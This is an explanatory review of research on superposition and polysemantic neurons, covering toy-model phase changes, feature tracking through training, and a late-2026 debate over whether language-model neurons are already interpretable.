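| Arrangement | Loss L | Complexity λ |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, with one feature left out | 0.069 | 7 |
| Hexagon | 0.048 | 8.5 |

The hexagon is more complex because storing the sixth feature fixes two more weights and a bias, which adds 3/2 to λ. The simpler pentagon has the lower free energy when there are few examples, but the hexagon does when there are more, because n grows faster than log n. The theory predicted a switch at about 600 examples, and Chen and colleagues found it between 600 and 700 when they sampled weights according to their probability.

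Chen and colleagues never saw this switch during training, although the hexagon's loss is 30% lower. Training moved through several arrangements of four features and sometimes on to a pentagon, and the loss plateaued at each one. Each drop in the loss came with a rise in estimated complexity. They started some of these runs near a four-feature arrangement because jumps are easier to see from there.

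They proposed that every jump in training corresponds to a switch that Bayesian learning would make as data grows. The jumps they observed fit this, with two possible exceptions where their analysis was inconclusive. But not every Bayesian switch has a corresponding jump in training, as the missing hexagon shows. One therefore can't use the jumps in a training run to map where the best arrangement changes.

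### Storing examples before features

The original toy network trained on unlimited data. Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, trained it on a fixed set of examples instead. They used 10,000 features, each active on 0.1% of inputs, and usually two hidden dimensions.

With few training examples, the network memorized its data. The feature directions were scattered irregularly, but the activation vectors of the training examples formed a regular polygon with one corner per example. Memorization works here because each example has about ten active features and two examples share an active feature only about 1% of the time, so whole examples behave much like features that never occur together. With many examples, the network stored five features in a pentagon and largely ignored the rest. As the dataset grew between these extremes, the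 loss on new data rose before it fell, a pattern known as double descent.

In a comment published with the paper, Adam Jermyn tested what determines when the network starts to store features. Changing the weight decay made no difference. Across very different levels of sparsity, the network started once each feature had appeared about ten times in the data, though the pattern was less clean with more dimensions.

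This looks like an abrupt change in the best arrangement, but a later note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023) attributes the confusing results at intermediate dataset sizes to poor optimization. When the researchers trained the networks with a variety of learning rates, memorizing gave the lowest training loss up to about 500,000 examples. The best arrangement switched only at that point, in a first-order phase change.

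By this standard, the original networks had switched too early, at roughly 10,000 examples, about a fiftieth of the number at the true crossing. Each feature appears about ten times in a dataset of that size, compared with about 500 times at the crossing. Jermyn's figure of ten therefore probably describes when networks learn the features during training, not when storing them becomes the best solution for the training data. The better-trained networks also changed gradually before the switch, memorizing clusters of similar examples instead of single ones. Anthropic presented the note as preliminary.

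A language model that can recite a passage might store it in a similar way, though nobody has shown this. Another of Jermyn's tests suggests that a network can store features and examples together. An example that appeared five times in a set of 30,000 replaced one of the five features in the pentagon.

### Partial and full representation

Changing the width of the toy network produces a smoother transition. Guo and colleagues found that the fraction of features a large toy network represents rises continuously with width until it reaches 1 at a critical width. Leaving a feature out adds the same loss at any width, whereas storing it causes interference that shrinks as the network gets wider. The critical width is roughly where the loss from interference equals the loss from leaving the feature out.

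Well below the critical width, the loss is proportional to the number of active features and depends only weakly on width. Well above it, doubling the width halves the loss, as in strong superposition, while doubling the number of active features almost quadruples the loss. The transition is therefore a bend in the loss curve, not a sudden drop. When features differ in frequency, the network must be wider to represent all of them, because it adds the rarest last.

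A bend may be easier to find in large models than a jump. Guo and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Sarkar and Deka, who trained narrow networks to imitate a language model. Below a certain width, the loss stopped at a floor, which fits the idea that these networks had to discard features. The critical width reportedly followed the same formula as in the toy network. But the formula depends on the total number of features and the number active at once, which researchers can only estimate for a language model.

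### Following latents through training

The most direct way to find out whether a large model's features appear abruptly is to examine copies of the model saved during training. Ge, Shu and colleagues did this in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) for two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They used 32 snapshots of each, from the random starting weights to step 143,000.

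Their method, a crosscoder, is a sparse autoencoder that reads all the snapshots at once. It produces a single list of latents, each with a separate direction for every snapshot. The sparsity penalty shrinks a latent's direction in snapshots where the latent isn't useful, so the direction's length in each snapshot indicates how strongly the latent is present there.

Some latents existed from the start, weakened suddenly around step 128, recovered and then slowly faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000 and reached full strength at different times. Some formed abruptly and others gradually. Latents that respond to the previous token mostly appeared between steps 1,000 and 5,000, while those that help the model continue a repeated sequence mostly appeared after step 10,000.

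So large models seem to have both kinds of feature, though the evidence is limited. The last eight snapshots are almost 14,000 steps apart, so a latent that formed over 10 steps would look the same as one that formed over 10,000. A latent that seems gradual could also combine several features that each appeared suddenly.

The shared starting point raises another problem for the guess about hidden jumps. Most latents changed direction so much around step 1,000 that their earlier and later directions were nearly orthogonal. This looks more like one reorganization of the whole layer than thousands of separate jumps. Ge and colleagues also measured how strongly a latent was present, whereas the jumps in the toy network were in a feature's share of a dimension.

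Other studies track latents over fewer snapshots. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) trained crosscoders on three checkpoints at a time and found linguistic features that emerged, persisted or disappeared. Comparing three checkpoints can show that a feature is new but not how quickly it formed.

*How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (2025) used separate autoencoders for six checkpoints, mostly spaced by factors of ten, of a model with 1.8 billion parameters. With separate dictionaries, a latent can seem to appear even if the model hasn't changed. Paulo and Belrose found that most latents in a Llama dictionary had no match when they retrained it on the same activations.

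### Splitting up a smooth loss curve

Another approach is to look for hidden jumps in the loss. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) offers an early hint of them in the language model BERT. A version of BERT trained with one kind of internal structure suppressed got better at using context in sudden steps, one context length after another, while its overall loss fell smoothly.

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, searched for such changes more systematically. They split the loss by token and by the direction in which the weights moved, then grouped tokens whose loss curves had similar shapes.

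They first trained a model with 9 million parameters to add three-digit numbers. Grouping tokens by their individual loss curves separated the digit positions, but not the skill of carrying a 1. In the best group, only 51% of the tokens involved a carry. Splitting the loss by direction as well produced a group in which 97% did. In a model with 40 million parameters trained on Wikipedia, the same method found groups for grammatical patterns. Some of these groups showed sudden changes where the ordinary loss curve was smooth.

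This is good evidence that an average can hide sudden improvements, but weaker evidence that such improvements are everywhere. Kangaslahti and colleagues counted breakthroughs by finding where each curve bends most sharply, and even a gradual curve has such a point. About 35% of the groups in the addition task had their breakthrough after the overall loss had leveled off, but this figure reflects when the breakthroughs happened more than how abrupt they were. The method also doesn't measure how features are arranged, so the sudden changes could come from something other than superposition.

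### Which concepts get their own latent

In Claude 3 Sonnet, a concept seems to have its own latent only if its frequency exceeds a threshold. Templeton and colleagues studied chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100–200 concepts in each category. For each concept, they gave the model a prompt naming it, had Claude describe the five most active latents, and asked a person to judge whether any description was specifically about that concept.

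Common concepts usually had a latent and rare ones usually didn't. A concept had a 50% chance of having one when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. By this rule, the largest dictionary, with about 12 million live latents, should have an even chance of including a concept that appears about once in 12 million tokens. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live latents for the same chance.

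This resembles the toy network, which drops rare features first, but the frequency threshold here is a property of the dictionary rather than the model. Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries of different sizes on the same model, and the threshold fell from about one in a million tokens for the smallest to one in 12 million for the largest. Claude could also list every London borough, although only about 60% of them had a latent in the largest dictionary.

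A dictionary can still represent a concept that has no latent of its own by combining several others. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City. The chance that a concept had its own latent didn't jump abruptly but rose along a smooth S-shaped curve as concepts became more common.

The text used to train the dictionaries was also very similar to the model's own training data, so the experiment can't separate the effect of how often the model saw a concept from the effect of how often the autoencoder saw it. Training new dictionaries for the same model on text with different concept frequencies would help separate the two.

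### Facts that a model learns all at once

The closest counterpart in language models to the phase diagram concerns memorized facts. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text and trained Pythia-design models of 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters on the mixture. They tested whether the models could fill in facts such as a person's birthplace.

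Models with 410 million parameters memorized almost none of the facts in a set of biographies when the biographies made up 30% or less of the training text, but about 80% of them when the share was 40%. Longer training barely helped below the threshold. When biographies made up 20% of the text, a model with 70 million parameters scored near zero even after training on each one about 3,000 times. Accuracy also rose sharply at a certain model size when the share was held fixed.

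Gu and colleagues explain this as a division of limited capacity, much as Scherlis and colleagues did for the toy network. A model learns the most useful patterns in web text first, so each further pattern is worth less. The biographies are all equally common, so each additional fact is worth about the same. The model therefore doesn't learn these facts until the next pattern in web text is worth less than a fact, and then it learns many at once.

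This abrupt change in what a model stores as frequency varies is close to the toy model's prediction. But the experiment measures recall, and the explanation is based on bits of information rather than directions, so it would work without superposition. The change is probably also sharper because the facts are equally frequent. If some were much more common than others, the facts would cross the threshold at different points and the total would rise more gradually.

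### Why the phase diagram remains untested

Nobody appears to have tested the phase diagram directly in a large model. Its axes are sparsity and importance, which researchers set for the toy network but don't know for a language model's features. Word frequency is only a rough guide to how often the model represents the corresponding concept, and a latent can fail to activate when its feature is present.

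Importance is even harder to measure. Researchers can remove a feature and see how much the loss rises, but this works only for features the model has kept. Plotting the diagram also requires the importance of the features the model left out. The diagram's boundaries also depend on what else the model has to store, as they did in the toy network.

Researchers could avoid some of these problems by adding an invented concept to the training text, as Gu and colleagues did with biographies. They would train several models that differ only in how often they see the concept, use a probe to find its direction in each model, and measure how much that direction overlaps with those of other features. A sudden change in the overlap at some frequency would support the phase diagram, but a gradual change would be harder to interpret, since features in the network that Scherlis and colleagues studied can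 move into superposition gradually.

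## The first polysemantic neurons re-examined, October to December 2026

The claim that image classifiers use superposition rested largely on two examples from a 2020 paper by Olah and colleagues: neuron 4e:55, which responds to both cats and cars, and a circuit that seemed to store a car feature in dog neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata, a co-author of that paper who now works at the AI company Goodfire, withdrew both examples. He calls the essay an informal working hypothesis. He mainly claims that most neurons make sense as they are, so researchers can study a network directly instead of first training a sparse autoencoder to untangle it.

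### Cats, cars and V shapes

Olah and colleagues' case that 4e:55 responds to both cats and cars relied heavily on feature visualization images. *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of Cammarata's essay, explains why he no longer trusts those images. The optimization adds whatever raises the neuron's activity. Because InceptionV1's training images include many cats and dogs, whiskers and fur can end up in the result even if the neuron responds to something simpler.

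Cammarata's team constrained the optimization to activate the network the way real images do, and also looked for images that suppress the neuron. With these changes to the method, 4e:55 looked like a detector for V shapes. Fox faces, jets of flame, the pointed fronts of cars and the spray from a fireboat excite it, while round faces, balls and wheels suppress it.

The flames and the fireboat are the most useful examples, because a neuron for cats or cars wouldn't be expected to respond to them. But a neuron could respond a little to any V and much more to cats. Plain drawings of V shapes would show how much of the response comes from the shape alone. Olah and colleagues tested their curve detectors in a similar way, using artificial curves. The suppressing images are less informative about how the rest of the network uses the neuron, because InceptionV1's ReLU turns every negative value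 into zero.

If the new description is right, neuron 4e:55 was never polysemantic, and only seemed so because the researchers lacked the right concept for it. Elhage and colleagues had thought this explanation unlikely but could not rule it out.

### A combination that nothing reads

The car circuit was the original example of superposition. Olah and colleagues assumed that later neurons could recover the car from the combination of dog neurons. That would be easy if, for example, a car added 1 to each of four dog neurons and any given dog activated only one of them. A later neuron that added up all four and subtracted 2 would then be active for cars and inactive for dogs.

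According to Cammarata, no later neuron uses the combination. His team used AI agents to trace the circuit and remove parts of it, and 高 reports that the team concluded the dog neurons detect objects that face the camera and look the same on both sides. They looked like dog neurons because the training images contain far more dogs than cars, so the optimization kept settling on dogs. The signal from a front-facing car passes through them to later circuits for both cars and dogs.

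On this account, "faces the camera" is one property of the car, and the network combines it with other properties. Olah later called this composition, and it does not require more features than neurons. The account also explains why the network would pass on a signal from a neuron that already responded only to cars. Olah and colleagues had taken this as a sign that the mixing was deliberate.

Losing this example matters because Cammarata never saw another such circuit and knows of no one who has published one. The "social security" neurons in the Pythia models are perhaps the closest case, but there the researchers added up the neurons' activities themselves. Still, one failed example in an image classifier is weak evidence about how other networks compute.

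### Why the late layers were messy

InceptionV1's last layer had almost no neurons that people could easily interpret. Elhage and colleagues thought this fitted their toy results, since features there are presumably sparser. Cammarata instead says that problems with the architecture made the later layers overflow, and that weak interpretability tools made them look even worse. Researchers have since improved the design of image models to help deep layers learn. Using these improvements with the same model size and training data, he found that 99–100% of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret.

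This is probably his best evidence. In the toy network, superposition depends on how many features there are per dimension, how sparse they are and how much they matter. Using the same images and a model of the same size should leave all three roughly unchanged. If a shortage of neurons had made the last layer messy, the layer should have stayed messy.

Superposition could still be present even where neurons look readable. Some modern image models, including the ConvNeXt architecture for which 高 reports a similar figure, have a residual stream. Superposition could have moved there, since the stream has no neurons that could look polysemantic. Readable neurons can also hide other features in their weak activations, as Elhage and colleagues suspected of their SoLU models.

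Cammarata also trained versions of the improved model across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions covered broader concepts rather than combining unrelated things. For example, a small model might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one has several neurons for specific kinds.

By contrast, when two features never occur together, the toy network stores them in opposite directions and doesn't merge them. If each photograph shows only one kind of car, the toy results would suggest that a network stores each kind separately, with no general "car" feature. But the toy network's features had nothing in common except how often they occurred. Sports cars and vans both have wheels and windows, so a general car neuron is useful and easy to build. Prieto and colleagues found something similar in networks they trained on word lists, where related features shared directions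 when space was short.

### How a neuron grows

Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixed neurons by what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron extends its response during training to related things, then to things related to those. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He traces the idea to a little-noticed part of Goh and colleagues' paper on CLIP.

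In another example from 高, a neuron for rapeseed flowers might come to respond to other yellow things, round things, a dog in a field of flowers, and finally broccoli. Someone who saw only the flowers and the broccoli would think the pairing was random.

The two explanations differ in what they imply about the things that share a neuron. Cammarata describes superposition as putting things together only because they don't interfere, in which case researchers can learn almost nothing from the grouping. This description doesn't quite fit the toy network, where correlations in the data influence which features share a dimension. But of the two explanations, only recursive generalization gives a reason to pair "diy" with "do it yourself" rather than with any other phrase that rarely occurs in the same place.

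A long enough chain of associations can connect almost anything, including flowers and broccoli. Watching the neuron during training partly guards against this, because "diy" has to appear before "do it yourself". Cammarata retrained the original InceptionV1, followed the least legible neurons he could find in this way, and found that their responses spread to related things. A useful control would be to give people pairs of things that different neurons respond to and see how often they can invent an equally good chain. Predicting from an early snapshot what a neuron will respond to next would be even better.

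### Counting the jobs of a neuron

The essay also reports a preliminary audit of a language model, Qwen3-32B. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of its "neuron poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Three years earlier, Bricken and colleagues had rated the median neuron in a one-layer model 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and the project Cammarata started at OpenAI to explain the neurons of GPT-2, a much older model than Qwen3-32B, had found only about 1.7% of them interpretable by its most generous measure.

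A pole is one sign of a neuron's activity. Many current language models use gated neurons, whose activity is

a = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x),

where x is the input from the residual stream and g and u are two directions that the neuron reads. SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU. When g·x is large and positive, the gate is open and the sign of a depends on u·x, so the neuron can be strongly positive or strongly negative. It then adds a × w to the residual stream, where w is a fixed vector.

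Counting poles separately makes the result harder to compare with the toy network. In the toy network's opposite pairs, two unrelated features share a dimension with opposite signs. If a gated neuron represented French and dogs this way, the audit would count two clean poles. Ruling this out would require knowing how often a neuron's two poles are unrelated.

Cammarata acknowledges how much the percentages depend on other choices. Including weaker activations gives a neuron more related meanings. For example, a neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with him. The audit's tool could also make a neuron seem more mixed than it was. It reported unrelated jobs for a *Titanic* neuron that was often detecting that the next word was "boat". The tool missed this because it looked only at earlier text. In the sets Cammarata examined more closely, about 97%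 of the neurons were not arbitrary mixtures, but these samples were small and covered strong activations. He doubts that a single score is very meaningful, but included one because early readers wanted at least a rough number.

The weak activations deserve more attention than the score. In the toy network that computed absolute values, many neurons responded most strongly to one primary feature and weakly to a mixture of others. That network would also look clean to someone who checked only the strong activations. Its secondary features were unrelated by design, however, whereas MAGA hats are plainly related to Trump. Raters could test whether this relation holds in general by looking at a random sample of weak activations without knowing which neuron they came from.

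### Removing the weak activations

Goodfire published a more systematic study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), on November 10. The study examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its layers has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token. When the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of the chosen experts' neuron activations to zero, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

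This puts a rough limit on how much the weak activations matter, including any features hidden in them. But rare features, which the toy network packs most tightly, contribute little to the average loss. OpenAI's work on GPT-4 also showed that a small rise in loss can correspond to a large drop in ability.

Sparse activity is not itself evidence against superposition. In the network that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained, few neurons were active when few features were active. It was still a case of superposition because each neuron was used for 10 to 12 features.

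Tigges and colleagues come closer to that question by counting what they call modes. For each neuron, they traced which earlier neurons activate it and which later ones use its output, then grouped the cases in which these connections were similar. Most neurons had a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect, and the rest had a few. A neuron for Colorado, for instance, also had a rare mode for tornadoes. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, but most seem to be shared far less than the neurons in Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's network.

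They also asked AI agents to describe each neuron in words and tested the descriptions in three ways:

- **Detection.** Given only the description, another model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.
- **Simulation.** The researchers removed a neuron and replaced its activity with values predicted from the description. Where the neuron was strongly active, this repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired.
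- **Synthesis.** The agents wrote text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The detection score is less impressive than it looks, because a judge can score well even when most of the passages it picks are wrong. Suppose a neuron is strongly active in 100 of 100,000 passages, and the judge correctly classifies 95% of those passages and 95% of the rest. It finds 95 of the 100 but also picks almost 5,000 others, so fewer than 2% of its choices are correct. Separating a neuron's passages from similar ones would also be harder than separating them from random text. The simulation test is more demanding, because it requires the right activity on each token and measures the effect on the model.

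Other researchers had already found signs that neurons were better units of analysis than their reputation suggested. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits traced through MLP neurons were as sparse as those traced through sparse autoencoder latents. If autoencoders were separating features that neurons mix together, circuits made of latents should need fewer parts.

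### What a neuron writes

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what a neuron contributes to the output, whereas most studies of polysemanticity examine what activates it. A neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector w to the residual stream, so they could interpret that vector directly. The work came out of a research fellowship at Anthropic and appeared on November 23.

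One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active when the model answers a question about a password-cracking program and when it answers one about the fourth Gospel. The program is called John the Ripper, and in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. An automated description based on what activates the neuron doesn't mention John. The conjoined neurons in CLIP, such as the one for Philadelphia and Philip, may have a similar explanation.

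Shone and Dunlap found that, in the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This tests superposition because a neuron that helps to compute ten unrelated features must have all ten directions in its output vector. Whenever it is active for one of them, it also writes the other nine, and other neurons have to cancel the errors. The low rate is therefore evidence against that kind of sharing, at least for concepts that contribute strongly enough for the method to detect.

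They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that a vector keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the model. And they looked at facts, which earlier studies had found to be spread over many neurons. Making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but those neurons mostly represent concepts related to the fact.

This suggests how a model could use what Olah calls composition, rather than superposition, to know more facts than it has neurons. The "John" neuron contributes to at least two facts, and other neurons could supply the rest of each fact.

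In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap tested the neurons on practical tasks. Neurons steered a model's behavior about as well as trained methods. They detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Sparse autoencoders had underperformed simple classifiers in much the same way, so this result does not favor either neurons or autoencoder features.

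### More neurons in larger models

According to a newsroomamerica.com report (October 2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch that leaves the hard problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings.

Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% don't necessarily conflict, because a researcher could know what most neurons respond to and still know little about how the neurons together produce an answer.

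The number of neurons involved makes this harder. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the removal experiment on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each model, the study measured how many neurons it had to keep on each token to hold the rise in loss to 2.9%. In every family of ordinary (dense) models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the number of neurons rose:

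| Model family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

These numbers measure how much a researcher would have to read. They don't show whether each neuron has one meaning, but they do suggest that the neurons don't all represent separate features. If 286,000 independent features of equal strength were active in a residual stream of 5,000 dimensions, the typical false signal would be √(286,000/5,000), or about 7.6, times as strong as a true one, and almost nothing could be read from the stream. Many of the neurons must therefore write much the same thing, or each contribute very little.

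inneratom-ai also questioned how far the result for Goodfire's model generalizes. That model has one shared expert that processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. If it counts too, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together brings the share needed down to 12%, which is still lower than for any Gemma 3 model.

The router may also make the neurons look more selective than they are. In two other mixture-of-experts models, the experts' neurons looked selective when the study examined only the tokens that the router sent them. Grouping the same tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective, so much of the apparent selectivity seemed to come from sorting the tokens. This may not apply to Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself. The study did not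 test the claim that 90% of poles have one main job, which inneratom-ai planned to examine next.

### The choice of test text

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, objected that the results depend on the text that researchers use to study the neurons. The hope for interpretability is that it will help to anticipate what a model does in unfamiliar situations, and a description that works on ordinary text might not. The post suggests trying new patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, random words, tokens known to cause strange behavior, system prompts and attempts to get around a model's safeguards.

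The history of polysemantic neurons supports this concern. Researchers had to search 10 billion tokens to learn what most strongly activates the "prime factors" neuron in Pythia.

Random words would be a particularly good test of superposition because they put unrelated features side by side, which ordinary text rarely does. If neurons combine unrelated features, the model's readings of those features should be noticeably less accurate on random words, whereas if they don't, errors should come mainly from overlaps in the residual stream.

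### Compression only in the residual stream

On November 27, Linsefors (2026) drew this distinction explicitly in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*. She expects something like superposition in a typical transformer's residual stream but not in its MLP neurons. She limits the claim to well-trained models near full capacity, since a model with spare capacity doesn't need superposition anywhere. She gives four reasons.

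Her first is that superposition everywhere would cause too much noise, a view that draws on her own work with toy models of computation. A simple calculation shows the problem. Suppose each feature uses r neurons, each neuron works for g features, and no two features share more than one neuron. To produce an output of 1, each of an active feature's neurons contributes 1/r. But each also contributes 1/r to its g − 1 other features. The squares of these false signals add up to

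r × (g − 1) × 1/r² = (g − 1)/r.

With n features on m neurons and r neurons per feature, each neuron represents g = rn/m features, so the total is n/m − 1/r. With twice as many features as neurons and six neurons per feature, the total is 1.83, compared with 1 for the true signal. Spreading each feature over more neurons doesn't reduce the total, because each neuron then represents more features.

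The same calculation may explain why Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim had to change the loss to get computation in superposition. Their network had 100 features and 50 neurons. Computing half the features and ignoring the rest gives an average loss of 0.5 per active feature. Under the usual squared error, sharing neurons gives a loss of 1.83, or 0.65 if the network shrinks its outputs to reduce the error, so ignoring half the features is better. When errors are raised to the fourth power instead, ignoring half still gives 0.5, but sharing gives only 6 × 11 × 1/6⁴, or about 0.05.

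A transformer would also repeat the process in every layer, and this repetition makes errors grow in the example based on Hänni and colleagues' work. Compressing only the residual stream causes much less error. When few features are active, the false signal in the residual stream is small, so a neuron that reads a single feature can remove it with a small negative bias and keep it from reaching the next layer.

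Linsefors also argues that the residual stream needs compression much more. For example, a model with 50 layers of 20,000 neurons would have a million neurons, all writing to the same stream. If the stream had 5,000 dimensions, there would be 200 neurons per dimension. Even if every neuron had only one meaning, their output vectors would have to overlap, unless nearly all of them repeated each other.

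Her third reason is that correcting the errors probably takes more neurons than superposition saves. Hänni and colleagues' scheme needs at least two extra ReLUs per value for rounding. A layer with 1,000 neurons would need at least 2,000 more, which could instead have computed 2,000 features without noise. Superposition therefore has to fit more than three features on each neuron to be worthwhile. In theory it can do so in very wide layers, but the known designs require enormous resources when 20 features are active at once.

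The last reason is that VPD, a method from Goodfire that breaks a model's weights into subcomponents, found fewer active subcomponents in the MLP layers than there are neurons. If these subcomponents correspond to what a layer computes, the layer has no shortage of neurons. But the count could be too low if the method merges separate computations, as sparse autoencoders sometimes do with features.

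Anthropic's position in August was partly compatible with this. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* still describes neurons as polysemantic, which Linsefors would presumably dispute for larger, well-trained models. But the harmful connections that Turner and colleagues measured pass through the residual stream and would exist even if every neuron had a single meaning.

### Limits and contradictions

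Under Linsefors's argument, the main toy network applies only to the residual stream, the part of a transformer it most resembles, so clean MLP neurons don't contradict it.

The results from late 2026 conflict with those from the toy networks that had hidden neurons. Those networks reliably developed polysemantic neurons when they had too few neurons and the features were sparse enough, and Elhage and colleagues expected real networks to show the same mixture of monosemantic and polysemantic neurons. The newer results suggest that polysemantic neurons are uncommon in current language models, though the evidence is less clear for weak activations and opposite poles. The conflict is sharpest in Cammarata's small image models, whose neurons were fewer but represented broader concepts instead of unrelated combinations.

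A similar experiment on language models would test this more directly. Researchers could train several models on the same text, with residual streams of the same width but progressively fewer neurons per layer. Raters who didn't know each model's size would look at each neuron's activations, including weak ones and both poles, and judge whether the things that share the neuron are related. If the toy networks with neurons are a good guide, unrelated combinations should become more common as the layers shrink.
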